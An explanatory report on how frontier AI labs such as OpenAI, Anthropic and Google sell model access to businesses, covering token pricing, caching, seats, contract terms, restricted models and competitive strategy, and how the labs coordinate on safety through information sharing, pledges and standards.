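# How frontier AI labs sell to businesses and coordinate with each other on safety

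## What do frontier AI labs sell to businesses, and what is a coordination body?

Frontier AI labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability. They earn much of their money by selling other businesses access to their models, and they compete hard for the same customers. They also work together on safety, partly through coordination bodies, which are organisations where competing developers share information, set standards or make joint commitments.

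There is no official list of frontier labs. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) defines frontier AI by what a model can do, and sets no threshold for model size or the computing power used in training. The frontier moves as models improve, so a company whose models don't keep up can cease to be a frontier lab.

### The companies

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT and the GPT models, is an independent company but, unusually, a nonprofit controls it. It began as a nonprofit in 2015, added a for-profit subsidiary in 2019 and reorganised in October 2025. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the business is now a public benefit corporation, which must by law advance a stated mission and consider all its stakeholders, not only shareholders. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the whole board of the business, although it held only 26% of the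 shares when the reorganisation closed. Microsoft held roughly 27%, and employees and other investors held the rest.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is independent too. Former OpenAI researchers founded it in 2021, and it is also a public benefit corporation. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company files before selling shares to the public in the United States, describes two layers of control. A trust whose trustees have no financial interest in the company can elect a majority of the directors. A company belonging to the seven founders has 50.1% of the votes on most other matters put to shareholders. Buyers of the ordinary shares therefore have a claim on the profits but cannot outvote the founders. Anthropic (2026) priced those shares at $83 each, and trading began on 19 November 2026. That made it the first frontier AI company on a stock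 exchange, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO*; OpenAI may follow as early as 2027.

Other large developers are part of bigger companies. Google DeepMind, which makes the Gemini models, is a unit of Google. It can use Google's chips and data centres, and Google can put Gemini into its search engine, phones and office software. xAI, which makes the Grok models, started in 2023 as a separate venture of Elon Musk's and became a subsidiary of his rocket company, SpaceX, in February 2026, as Fortune (2026) reported. It is debatable whether xAI is still mainly a lab. SpaceX's AI revenue comes mainly from renting data-centre capacity to other developers, not from its own models, according to Khaleej Times' *SpaceX quarterly revenue jumps, beats estimates as AI business surges* (2026).

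*Frontier Model Competition Is Wide Open as Anthropic Closes the Gap* (Weber and Renbarger, 2025) named the social-media company Meta as a fifth contender beside OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, and described Mistral in Europe and Cohere in Canada as national champions. Chinese labs such as DeepSeek and Moonshot AI compete differently, by publishing their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Customers can then adapt the models and run them on computers of their choice.

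The list is much shorter when measured by sales. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) puts the combined sales of OpenAI and Anthropic at an annual rate of more than $100 billion in August 2026, and every other dedicated model developer, a category that excludes Google, below $1 billion when last counted.

These rivals also do a lot of business with each other. Google has invested in Anthropic, supplies it with computing power and offers Claude to its cloud customers alongside Gemini. Microsoft, a large shareholder in OpenAI, offers Claude on its cloud platform. Anthropic and Google both rent computing capacity from SpaceX. So the companies are used to signing contracts with competitors, but those contracts cover chips, data centres and sales rather than safety.

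### What a customer buys

The German insurer Allianz, for example, uses AI to handle insurance claims. In Australia, storms often cut the power and spoil the food in homeowners' refrigerators. Claims for this food are small, but a storm produces many of them at once, when claims staff are busy with damaged houses. In July 2025 Allianz launched a system called Project Nemo to handle food claims under 500 Australian dollars.

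Allianz's *When the storm clears, so should the claim queue* follows an imaginary customer, Laura, who files a claim for $250 of food after a 20-hour power cut. Suppose her form and the relevant pages of her policy come to 600 words, and the insurer wants a frontier lab's model to read them.

The first step is to cut the text into tokens, the units a model reads and writes. A token can be a whole word, part of one, or a punctuation mark. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* gives three-quarters of an English word as a rough average, so Laura's 600 words become about 800 tokens. The count varies by language and model.

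The insurer's claims software sends those words to the lab through an API (application programming interface), which lets one company's program send requests to another's and get answers back. Nobody at the insurer has to paste the words into a chat window. The request contains the text and an instruction, such as "check whether the policy covers spoiled food."

The lab's or a cloud provider's computers then run the model on the request, a step called inference. Training, which produces the model, is a large cost that comes before the first sale. Inference costs money every time a claim arrives, so labs charge for most business use by the amount of text that goes through the model.

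Labs charge separately for input tokens, the text the customer sends, and output tokens, the text the model produces, usually at different prices. Many current models also generate reasoning tokens, which are working text produced before the answer. The customer doesn't see these in the answer but pays for them as output, so a one-word reply such as "covered" can cost more than its length suggests.

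So far the model has answered one question, but an agent can do more. The World Internet Conference defines an AI agent as a system that can plan and carry out tasks of several steps, use tools and interact with its surroundings, with relatively little human intervention. Project Nemo uses seven agents. A planner starts the process, and a security agent watches over the data. One agent checks Laura's cover, another checks whether there was a storm, and another looks for signs of fraud. A payout agent calculates the sum. Finally, an audit agent reviews the process and writes a summary for a human employee, who decides whether to pay. According to Allianz, the steps before the human review take less than five minutes, and the whole claim now takes a day or a few hours instead of several days. These are the insurer's own figures for a simple type of claim, so they are a poor guide to how agents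 would handle a disputed injury.

A lab can earn more from a customer that moves from single questions to agents. If each of the seven agents read Laura's 800 tokens once, the insurer would pay for 5,600 input tokens on a claim that a single request could have covered with 800. Spending now depends on how much work a customer hands over, and can grow without any new employees using the product. Sacra's *Anthropic*, a profile by a firm that researches private companies, makes the same point about coding agents, which may call a model many times while they read, edit and test code.

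Anthropic said in February 2026 that its business customers usually start with one of three products: the API, the programming agent Claude Code, or Claude for Work, a version of its assistant for employees. Large customers tend to combine them. Under a partnership with Anthropic, for example, Allianz is putting Claude on an internal platform open to all its staff, giving Claude Code to thousands of its programmers, and working with the lab to build agents for motor and health claims.

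### Run rate and recognised revenue

News reports about these companies usually quote a "run rate", which is recent sales scaled up to a full year. It is easy to mistake for a year's income. Recognised revenue is the amount a company has earned over a period under accounting rules. The two figures are about the same when sales are steady, but they can differ widely when sales are climbing every month.

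Anthropic in 2025 is a good case. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison has collected the company's announcements, and in one that Willison (2026) quotes, Anthropic gave its run rate at the end of 2025 as approximately $9 billion. Its recognised revenue for the whole of that year was $4.59 billion, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus*. The arithmetic is short:

$9 billion ÷ 12 = $0.75 billion a month at the year's end; $4.59 billion ÷ 12 = $0.38 billion in an average month.

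Both figures can be right because Anthropic was selling about twice as much at the end of the year as in a typical month, and the run rate projects those final sales over a full year.

The exact formula is less certain. Willison (2026) relays a Reuters Breakingviews report, based on an unnamed source, that Anthropic multiplies its last 28 days of usage-based sales by 13 (to cover 364 days), multiplies its monthly subscription income by 12, and adds the two. This method assumes that customers who pay by use will keep using the models at the same pace, which they may not. The assumption matters a lot because usage brought in 79% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026.

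Comparing two labs by run rate can also mislead because they may count the same sale differently. According to You and Bye, when a customer buys tokens through a cloud platform, Anthropic counts the full price as revenue, while OpenAI counts only the share that the cloud provider passes on. If the customer pays $100 and the provider keeps $20, Anthropic would report $100 and OpenAI would report $80.

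### Four kinds of coordination

Labs that compete in this market can coordinate on safety in at least four ways, which differ mainly in how much freedom each company gives up.

Sharing information is the least demanding form of coordination, because a lab that learns from a rival about a new way around its safeguards still decides for itself how to respond. In March 2025 the member companies of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, agreed to exchange information about flaws in their models, threats such as attempts to gain unauthorised access to them, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, according to the Forum's *FMF Information Sharing*.

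A joint pledge goes further because outsiders can hold a company to it. Companies including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI have signed the code of practice that accompanies the European Union's AI Act. The code commits them to tracking serious incidents and reporting them to the EU's AI Office.

Technical standards apply to the product itself. Anthropic's Model Context Protocol, for example, defines a common way for applications to offer tools and data to AI systems. Its purpose is compatibility, whereas a safety standard might specify how to run a test or what an incident report must contain. Either kind coordinates the labs only to the extent that rivals follow the same standard.

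The most demanding kind of coordination body regulates its own members. In American finance, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority writes rules for brokerage firms and can fine or expel those that break them. A government agency supervises the Authority. The AI labs have only begun planning something similar.

Governments could do some of these jobs instead, but many are not yet equipped to. The World Internet Conference assessed 24 countries and found that fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements in areas such as reporting incidents and sharing near misses. Where no public system exists, the labs' own arrangements may be the only way for one company to warn another.

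### Why competition makes this difficult

OpenAI and Anthropic are competing for the same corporate customers, Fortune (2026) reported in August. According to Sacra, companies often use both labs at once and shift work between them whenever a new release changes which model does a task best. A customer who pays by the token can switch models from one day to the next, provided its software can use either.

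Delaying a release can lose a lab business. Suppose two labs each have a new model nearly ready, and one spends an extra month testing for dangerous behaviour. During that month its rival may have the better product, and some customers will use that instead. The careful lab bears the whole cost of the delay, but if the tests prevent a serious accident, much of the benefit goes to people who are not its customers.

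Labs sometimes accept such costs. Anthropic disclosed that it had delayed training a powerful new model over security concerns while it was racing to meet demand for Claude, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues*. Safety can also reduce sales more directly. Anthropic estimated that customers who broke its usage policy or commercial terms brought in 5–7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, so enforcing its rules means turning away paying customers. One company's account of itself is weak evidence of how labs behave in general, but it does show that safety and sales can conflict in practice.

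Some buyers may reward caution. When Allianz announced its partnership with Anthropic, Allianz's chief executive, Oliver Bäte, cited the lab's focus on safety and transparency. But such praise is normal in a press release, and it doesn't show whether Allianz would have waited an extra month, or paid a higher price, for a more thoroughly tested model.

The basic commercial case for coordinating is that if all the labs took the extra month together, none would lose customers to another lab in the group. This case weakens if a capable developer stays outside the agreement, since that developer could take the business the others had put off. An agreement among competitors about when to release their products is also the kind of agreement that competition authorities investigate.

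## How do businesses pay for frontier models?

Businesses mostly pay frontier labs based on usage. In 2025, Anthropic earned about $3.8 billion from customers who paid by usage and $789 million from subscriptions, according to Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026), a split of roughly 83% to 17%. OpenAI has not filed a public prospectus, so there is no audited split to compare with Anthropic's.

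### Paying by the token

The standard charge is a price per million tokens, and output costs several times as much as input. In November 2026 the most capable general models from OpenAI and Anthropic had the same basic prices:

| Price per million tokens | GPT-6.2 Astra | Claude Fable 5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Uncached input | $8.00 | $8.00 |
| Cache write, cheapest rate | $10.00 (lasts 30 minutes) | $10.00 (lasts 5 minutes) |
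| Cache read | $0.40 | $0.20 |
| Output | $40.00 | $40.00 |

These prices come from OpenAI's *Flagship models* and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* as of 21 November, except for Claude's cache-write price, which is calculated from the input price. Anthropic's *Pricing* sets a five-minute cache write at 1.25 times that price.

Caching can save money because many requests begin with the same text, such as a company's instructions or a long contract. The customer pays 25% more than the input price for the lab to store that text in processed form (a cache write). Reusing the stored text in a later request (a cache read) costs 2.5% or 5% of the input price. If no request reuses the text before it expires, the customer has paid the extra 25% without saving anything.

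Customers can also pay more for speed, or less if they are willing to wait. A million output tokens from GPT-6.2 Astra cost $40 at the standard rate, $80 in Fast mode and $120 in Ultrafast mode. The Ultrafast price doubles on 1 March 2027. Background jobs cost $28 with a two-hour window and $24 with an eight-hour window. The price falls to $20 in batch mode, where a customer submits many requests together and collects the results later. Anthropic also halves its prices for batch jobs and doubles them for fast ones. Jobs that can wait are useful to a lab because it can run them when its computers would otherwise be idle.

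Very long requests can cost more per token. Once the input passes 272,000 tokens, OpenAI doubles the input price and raises the output price by half for the whole request, according to TrustList's *GPT-6.2 Astra* (2026). Anthropic charges its ordinary rate up to a million tokens. Sending 300,000 tokens (about 225,000 English words) costs $4.80 at OpenAI and $2.40 at Anthropic, excluding output. Both labs charge 10% more to keep processing in a particular region, which for Anthropic means the United States.

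Big customers may pay less than any of this. Anthropic negotiates volume discounts case by case and doesn't publish the results.

A customer that pays by the token bears the whole risk of heavy use. An agent that spends an hour making no progress can cost as much as one that spends the hour fixing the problem. The lab worries about light use. Anthropic, for example, has to pay for much of its computing capacity even if customers use Claude less than it expected.

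### What one task costs

The token bill for any task is the sum of four products:

cost = (uncached input × input price + cache writes × write price + cache reads × read price + output × output price) ÷ 1,000,000

The quantities are in tokens, and the prices are per million tokens.

A programming agent might fix a bug in ten steps, starting with a request that contains 50,000 tokens of instructions and code. At each step, the model writes 1,000 tokens and a tool, such as a testing program, returns another 4,000. The agent resends the whole conversation each time, so the requests grow from 50,000 tokens to 95,000. Together they total 725,000 input tokens, most of them repeated text.

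Without caching, the customer pays the full input price for all 725,000 tokens. With caching, the customer writes 90,000 tokens to the cache and reads 630,000 back. The last 5,000 can be sent as ordinary input, since no later request reuses them.

| | Tokens | GPT-6.2 Astra | Claude Fable 5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncached input | 5,000 | $0.04 | $0.04 |
| Cache writes | 90,000 | $0.90 | $0.90 |
| Cache reads | 630,000 | $0.25 | $0.13 |
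| Output | 10,000 | $0.40 | $0.40 |
| **Total with caching** | | **$1.59** | **$1.47** |
| **Total without caching** | | **$6.20** | **$6.20** |

Caching cuts this bill by about three-quarters. Claude is slightly cheaper here, but a small change can reverse the order. If the agent waits ten minutes for a manager's approval before its last step, Anthropic's five-minute cache will have expired, and paying full price again for 90,000 tokens will add about $0.70. OpenAI's cache would still be available, provided the whole task took less than half an hour.

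The comparison also assumes that both models need the same number of steps and split the same text into the same number of tokens, which is unlikely. Token counts can differ even between models from the same company. According to Anthropic, a newer tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, may produce up to 35% more tokens than its predecessor from the same text.

Caching saves less when an agent rereads less text. In Anthropic's example, a one-hour coding session with 50,000 tokens of input costs $0.705 without caching and $0.525 with it, a saving of only about a quarter. The example leaves out the charge for writing to the cache.

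Long tasks are disproportionately expensive. Oz, in *How to Cut Claude Token Costs*, points out that the bill grows with the square of a session's length, because every step resends all the earlier ones. If the agent above needed 20 steps instead of ten, the uncached bill would rise from $6.20 to $16.40. (It would not quite quadruple, because the opening 50,000 tokens make up so much of each request.)

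### Seats, commitments and other charges

A seat is a subscription for one employee. Anthropic lists its Team plan, for organisations with two to 150 members, at $25 a month for a standard seat and $125 for a premium one, or $20 and $100 for customers who pay yearly. The price includes usage up to a limit, so Anthropic bears the cost of heavy use below that limit. An employee who reaches it has to wait, unless the company has agreed to pay for extra usage. The most expensive models can have a tighter limit. For example, standard Team seats include Fable 5.2 for only half of the weekly allowance, according to Goel's *Anthropic launches Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 with faster AI capabilities*.

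Larger companies on Anthropic's Enterprise plan pay a seat fee that covers access but no usage, plus the API rate for every token, according to *How am I billed for my Enterprise plan?* Runbear, a software vendor, puts the fee at $20 a month and reports that until late 2025 Enterprise seats cost more but came with discounted tokens. Anthropic is moving the remaining customers off older seat types as their contracts renew. The change shifts the risk of heavy use from Anthropic to its customers.

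For programmers, the tokens can cost far more than the seat. Claude Code costs an average of $13 per developer per day of use, according to Anthropic documentation quoted by Morph, another vendor. At that average, a developer who used it 20 days a month would use $260 in tokens on top of the $20 seat fee.

OpenAI's Business and Enterprise seats included its top model in October 2026, with a cap on messages, according to Yotta Labs (2026). OpenAI also publishes token prices for work done inside ChatGPT, so businesses sometimes pay more than the seat fee.

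Some large customers commit to spending a minimum amount over one or more years. They owe that amount even if their employees use the models less than expected, and they pay extra for any use above it. These commitments make a lab's income more predictable. But according to Reuters, Anthropic warned in its prospectus that many of its biggest customers had no long-term contract and could reduce or stop their spending.

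A customer who reserves capacity pays a fixed hourly or monthly price for a set amount of processing power, however much of it they use. Requests beyond that amount have to wait or are billed at the ordinary price.

Anthropic and OpenAI also charge for particular actions. Both charge $10 for 1,000 web searches, plus the cost of the tokens in the search results. Anthropic adds $0.08 for each hour an agent runs on its hosted service, and OpenAI charges $0.05 a minute for an active voice conversation.

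Businesses pay these charges whether or not the AI succeeds. A price per result, such as a fee for each customer complaint the AI resolves, would put the risk on the seller, who would lose money on any complaint that took too many tokens. Neither lab's price list includes such a fee, but a software company that builds on their models can offer one to its own customers and take on the risk itself.

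### Why bills rise when prices fall

The price of a given grade of model has dropped quickly. Claude Opus 4 cost $15 per million input tokens and $75 per million output tokens in May 2025. Its successor, Opus 4.5, cost $5 and $25 that November, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 arrives with Anthropic cutting prices by two-thirds*. By October 2026, Opus 5.5 cost $4 and $20.

But customers are buying many more tokens. A single question with 5,000 tokens of input and 500 of output cost about 11 cents on Opus 4. The ten-step programming task costs about 80 cents on Opus 5.5, even with caching. So a company that has gone from asking questions to handing over whole tasks pays about seven times as much per task as it did per question, although the price of a token has fallen by 73%.

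Customers also move up to more expensive models. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Pricing* still listed GPT-5, the company's flagship in 2025, at $1.25 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. GPT-6 Astra, the new flagship that month, cost $10 and $50, so a customer who always wanted OpenAI's best model saw the price per token rise.

Anthropic reported net revenue retention of about 900% as of September 2026, according to The Indian Express. For every $100 its customers were spending a year earlier, those same customers were spending about $900, even after accounting for those who cut back or left.

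Price per token is a poor guide to the cost of a finished task. In tests by the firm Artificial Analysis, GPT-6.2 Astra averaged $4.00 a task, compared with $6.24 for its predecessor, according to Mynavi News' *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表 トークン効率を高め性能も向上* (2026). The cost per task fell 36%, although OpenAI had cut its input and output prices by only 20%. The smaller GPT-6.2 Sol cost $1.01 a task and scored 57 points to Astra's 62. For work that doesn't need the higher score, choosing a smaller model saves more than the batch discount does.

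There is little evidence that customers are cutting back. Forrester, a research firm that advises technology buyers, wrote in June 2026 that consumption costs had already led some organisations to pull back, but its *Anthropic’s Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise AI* gives no names or numbers. Enterprise administrators can cap spending for each user and for the whole organisation, according to a copy of Anthropic's price list at ratemypricing. Net revenue retention of 900% suggests that increases elsewhere far outweighed any cuts customers made, at least until September.

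Forrester also expected Anthropic to raise its prices to more realistic levels once it had public shareholders, because Forrester considered AI usage partly subsidised. Anthropic has since cut the list price of its top model by 20%, in early November, and OpenAI made the same cut about a week later. But Anthropic's shares only began trading after both cuts, so it is too early to call the forecast wrong.

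### Contract terms beyond the price

For a bank or a hospital, the terms on data may matter more than the price. By default, Anthropic keeps customers' prompts to its Fable models and the responses for 30 days to monitor for safety problems. For businesses that can't let a supplier keep their data, Anthropic is preparing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which will run automated monitoring on data that stays in the customer's own storage. Until it is ready, eligible customers can use Fable 5.2, Anthropic's most capable general model, with zero data retention, and therefore without the monitoring that relies on stored conversations.

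OpenAI faces a similar trade-off with health data. American health companies need an agreement that OpenAI offers only for services with zero retention or modified abuse monitoring, according to *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), an independent profile of one of OpenAI's models.

Many businesses also want a promise that the lab won't train future models on their data. Anthropic's Team plan includes one, according to Zenken's *Claude Team Plan Deep Dive 2026* (2026), a vendor's guide. OpenAI customers who had fine-tuned the older model o4-mini, adapting it with their own examples, paid half as much to run it if they agreed to share data with OpenAI.

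Uptime is the share of time that a service works. A 99.9% uptime guarantee allows about 43 minutes of failure in a 30-day month. If the provider misses the target, it usually credits the customer's next bill, but the credit may be worth much less than the lost business. Interruptions do happen, as when customers lost access to Claude Fable 5 for a time before Anthropic restored it. A company that can't tolerate an interruption needs a second model ready to take over.

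If a model's output resembles someone's copyrighted text, the copyright owner may sue the business that published the output. Under an indemnity, the lab defends the customer and pays the damages, usually on condition that the customer followed the lab's rules and did not try to copy anything. OpenAI and Anthropic began offering business customers this protection around the end of 2023.

The contract also limits what customers may do with the model, and a customer that breaks the rules can lose access. Cutting off access may take a while, since Anthropic says it keeps earning money from such customers while it investigates them.

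Finally, labs retire models much sooner than most companies would like to rebuild their software. OpenAI set 14 October 2026 as the date it would remove GPT-5.5 from ChatGPT and its programming tool Codex, according to Business Today's *OpenAI expands GPT 6 lineup with Sol and Luna models*. The date can depend on where the customer bought the model. Anthropic has retired Claude Haiku 3.5 from its own service, but Amazon and Google kept it on their clouds. A replacement may answer the same request differently, so a business has to test its software again. Customers with fine-tuned models are worse off, because they lose their adapted version when OpenAI withdraws the underlying model. OpenAI has also closed fine-tuning to new users.

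### Models that only approved customers can buy

Some models have a list price but aren't for sale to everyone. In November 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which share an underlying model. Any paying business can use Fable, but its safeguards send many questions about cybersecurity and biology to older, less capable models. Mythos is for organisations that need help with those subjects. Anthropic restricts it to verified organisations in fields such as cybersecurity and life sciences, according to Business Today's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*. Security teams apply through Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program, and a separate programme gives life-science researchers access to advanced capabilities in their field.

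Approved customers pay the same $8 and $40 for Mythos as for Fable, so a company can't get access by offering to pay more. Most companies wouldn't gain much from Mythos anyway. On a test of scientific research tasks, it scored 75.3% and Fable scored 74.6%.

OpenAI restricts some of its models too, but its pricing is less uniform. GPT-6 Cyber, for approved security work, costs $20 and $100, twice as much as the ordinary GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6 Rosalind, the life-science counterpart, costs the same as Astra. Cyber's higher price could reflect the cost of vetting customers or what security firms are willing to pay. OpenAI allowed access to an earlier Rosalind model only for approved internal research.

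These restrictions also affect ordinary customers, because safeguards sometimes block harmless work. A company that makes vaccines, for example, may get answers from a weaker model until Anthropic approves its application. Anthropic says that Fable 5.2 produced about 55% fewer unnecessary blocks than Fable 5.1 in early testing.

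## How do the leading developers' business strategies differ?

OpenAI and Anthropic charge almost the same prices for their best models, but they reached business customers in different ways. OpenAI started with consumers and then sold to their workplaces, while Anthropic concentrated on programmers and the companies that employ them. Google can add Gemini to products its customers already buy.

### OpenAI

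OpenAI (2026) says its products reach more than a billion people a week and more than two million businesses. About 100 million people, or 8.5% of ChatGPT's weekly users, pay for it, according to an investor presentation cited in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026). The free users still help OpenAI sell to businesses, because people who use ChatGPT at home need little training to use it at work.

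This popularity didn't help much with programmers at first. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said the company barely came up in discussions about coding in the first half of 2026, according to Mint's *OpenAI had ‘rough’ first half of year before coding takeoff, Brockman Says*. Sales picked up in the third quarter, after OpenAI released a stronger model and ChatGPT Work, a product for office tasks. Businesses then overtook consumers as OpenAI's largest source of revenue.

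OpenAI is now selling its coding agent, Codex, to people who don't write code. By June, about a fifth of Codex's five million weekly users were in non-technical jobs, and that group was growing more than three times as fast as developers, according to Expansión's *OpenAI ya genera 40% de sus ingresos con empresas* (2026). OpenAI has packaged Codex for six kinds of work, including sales and investment banking, and connected it to the programs where companies keep customer records and data.

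Customers have a reason to stay with Codex because replacing it means rebuilding those connections. OpenAI can more easily lose customers who need simpler work done, such as processing invoices. It sells a cheap model, GPT-6.1 Terra, for these jobs, and a customer who bought it for the price can leave when another company charges less.

### Anthropic

Anthropic has no advertising or cloud business, so nearly all its revenue comes from its AI tools. Most of that revenue comes from large customers. As of September 2026, more than 11,900 customers had each paid at least $100,000 over the previous year, including about 250 that had paid at least $10 million, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic IPO Filing Shows Customers Paying Over $1M A Year* (2026). Sacra calculates that the more than 11,900 customers brought in 74% of revenue and about 40 million smaller customers brought in the rest.

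Claude Code won many of these accounts. At Uber, the share of engineers using it rose from 32% to 84% between December 2025 and March 2026, according to Tech Times' *Claude Overtakes ChatGPT in U.S. Business AI Payments for the First Time* (2026). It cost between $500 and $2,000 per engineer each month, and Uber used up its annual AI budget in four months. The engineers evidently liked the product, but costs that high also give a company a reason to look for something cheaper.

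Customers may also leave for a better model. Anthropic's quarterly growth slowed from 145% to 45% in the third quarter of 2026. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator Zvi blames several unpopular Claude models, a strong new model from OpenAI, and Anthropic's policy of keeping data from its Fable models. The prospectus gives some support to the part about models. More than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in its latest quarter came from models less than six months old, according to TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions*. Customers who upgrade that quickly may switch if another lab releases a better model.

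Anthropic's reliance on programmers is a further risk. Ramp, which sells payment cards and expense software to businesses, tracks its customers' AI spending. In *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*, Ramp's lead economist, Kharazian (2026), reports that in October engineering teams accounted for 72% of the spending Ramp could assign to a department, down from a summer peak. Customer-support teams' share rose from 0.8% in June to 13.3% in October. Kharazian thinks much of the support work could go to cheaper, faster models instead of the expensive ones programmers use.

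### Google

Google sells Gemini through its cloud, in its office software and directly through an API. Paid monthly users of Gemini Enterprise, its AI product for workplaces, grew 40% in one quarter, according to Alphabet's *2026 Q1 Earnings Call* (2026). It is hard to judge the product's size from this growth rate without a starting number.

Google's cloud revenue roughly doubled in a year, to $30.7 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and chief executive Sundar Pichai named AI infrastructure and services as the main reason (Huamani, 2026, *Google misses Wall Street expectations, Alphabet stock sinks in early after-hours trading*). Some of this revenue comes from rivals. Anthropic plans to spend $111 billion on Google's cloud under its current contracts, so Google earns something even when a business prefers Claude to Gemini. Google also designs its own AI chips, which makes it less dependent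 on Nvidia's.

A company that already keeps its email and databases with Google can start using Gemini without approving a new supplier. It can just as easily switch to Claude on the same cloud. Google would still have the company as a cloud customer, whereas Anthropic may have nothing else to sell to a business that stops using Claude.

### xAI and Meta

xAI, now called SpaceXAI, is growing fast from a small base. In October, 6.3% of Ramp's customers paid it, up from 4.1% a month earlier. Kharazian thinks it is following Anthropic's path, with a coding product first and then a popular general agent, and expects it to push down its rivals' prices. Most of its business customers are too new to show whether they will stay. Meanwhile it rents computing capacity to Anthropic for up to $120.5 billion over terms extending into 2029, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of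 catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026).

Meta earns its money from advertising, so it can afford to give models away or sell them cheaply. Fortune reported that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, says more than 10 million people have used its Muse AI, but that figure doesn't separate businesses from consumers. Companies that built on Meta's earlier Llama models could download them, so they can switch to another developer's models without having a subscription to cancel.

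### Cohere and Mistral

Canada's Cohere and France's Mistral sell to customers that don't want to send their data to an American lab. A defence ministry may forbid it, and a bank may want the model on computers that its own staff control. Cohere and Mistral can install a model in the customer's data centre or on a cloud in the customer's country, and charge for the licence and for the engineers who adapt the model.

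In the summer of 2026, Anthropic received an order to block foreign nationals from its top models, and the only way to comply in time was to switch them off for everyone, as Jan Karstens of the software company Avantra recalls in ITPro's *What enterprises can learn from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus about vendor dependency* (2026). A model on the customer's own computers would have kept running, which is one reason such a model may be worth paying for.

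Procurement rules and the work of installing a model help Cohere and Mistral keep their customers. The two companies could lose those customers if the American labs' models became much better, or if those labs found ways to meet the same rules. Anthropic's plan to run its safety monitoring on data in the customer's own storage is a step toward meeting them. A customer with enough engineers could also download a free model and run it without a supplier.

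### How a developer earns money from a free model

The models that Chinese labs publish are free to download, but running a large one takes expensive chips and people to maintain them, so most businesses would rather pay another company by the token to run it. The developer can sell that service, but so can any cloud company with a copy of the weights.

Suppose a million tokens cost $1.00 to process, and the developer charges $1.50 to recover part of what it spent on training. A cloud company that spent nothing on training can charge $1.20 and still profit. The developer then has to cut its price or offer something extra, such as faster service or early access to its next model.

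Some developers limit this competition through their licences. Meta's licence for Llama, for example, required companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask for separate permission. Others, such as Mistral, have published some models and kept some for paying customers. Alibaba gives away many of its Qwen models and can earn money when people run them on its cloud service. A developer can also charge for adapting a free model to a company's needs.

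Customers choose downloadable models because they are free and give the customer control. Nobody can retire a model that a business has already downloaded. That control also makes switching easy, and a customer may switch as soon as another free model does better.

Open models are close enough to the frontier to put pressure on prices. They trail closed models by about four months on average, according to an Epoch AI estimate that TechCentral.ie cites. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro costs half as much as Claude Opus 5.5. On Vercel, a platform that routes developers' requests to different models, open models processed more than half of all text in August, up from 13% in April. Anthropic still received nearly two-thirds of the spending. Developers there may be giving routine work to open models and paying for Claude when a task is hard.

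Few American businesses have gone that far. *4 charts on China vs. the American AI Labs* (Kharazian, 2026) reports that in June, 5.8% of Ramp's AI-buying customers used platforms that offer many models, including open and Chinese ones. Of those firms, 96.4% also used OpenAI or Anthropic. Their median AI spending was $248 per employee, compared with $10.59 for all AI buyers. The measure is rough because it would miss a company that runs a downloaded model on its own computers. Still, a customer can get a better price without leaving its supplier if it can show that it has an alternative.

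### Switching costs

A switching cost is the money or time a customer must spend to change suppliers. Changing the model behind an API may take only a few lines of code, but the customer then has to adjust instructions written for the old model, test the results, reconnect any tools its agents use and perhaps put the new supplier through a security review. A business that sends single questions might finish in a day, while an insurer with seven agents handling claims could need much longer.

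Analysts disagree about how well coding tools protect the labs from losing customers. In *Anthropic beats OpenAI on business adoption*, Kharazian (2026) writes that the cost of switching between Claude Code and Codex is minimal. PitchBook (2026), which researches private companies, argues that Claude Code protects Anthropic because customers have built it into how they produce software. In Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*, the analyst Harrison Rolfes says Anthropic still has to become that hard to replace.

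Spending has moved quickly. OpenRouter, which gives customers access to many labs' models through one connection, examined about 120,000 companies. Anthropic's share of their combined spending on Anthropic and OpenAI fell from three-quarters at the start of 2026 to roughly half by September, Mint reports. Some of the change may have been new spending on OpenAI rather than work taken away from Anthropic. OpenRouter's customers have also chosen a service that makes switching easy, so a customer such as a bank would probably move more slowly.

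Other businesses say they are very dependent on their AI suppliers. In a Zapier poll of 500 American executives, 47% said their enterprise would stop functioning properly if its main AI supplier shut off service the next day. Zapier has a commercial interest in this result because it sells software that connects other companies' products. A company that couldn't cope with a sudden shutoff could also still be able to switch suppliers with three months' notice.

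When companies do switch, they cite security and safety about as often as price and performance. In a 2024 survey by the investment firm Menlo Ventures, quoted in Willison (2024), 46% cited security and safety, 44% price and 42% performance. This is some evidence that safety can win customers, but the survey combined safety and security in one answer, and many buyers may have been thinking about protecting their own data rather than about dangerous AI.

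### Why firms buy from several labs

A company may buy from more than one developer because its engineers prefer one model and its sales team another. A second supplier also helps during an outage and in price negotiations. JPMorgan Chase, for example, has agreements covering cybersecurity models from both OpenAI and Anthropic.

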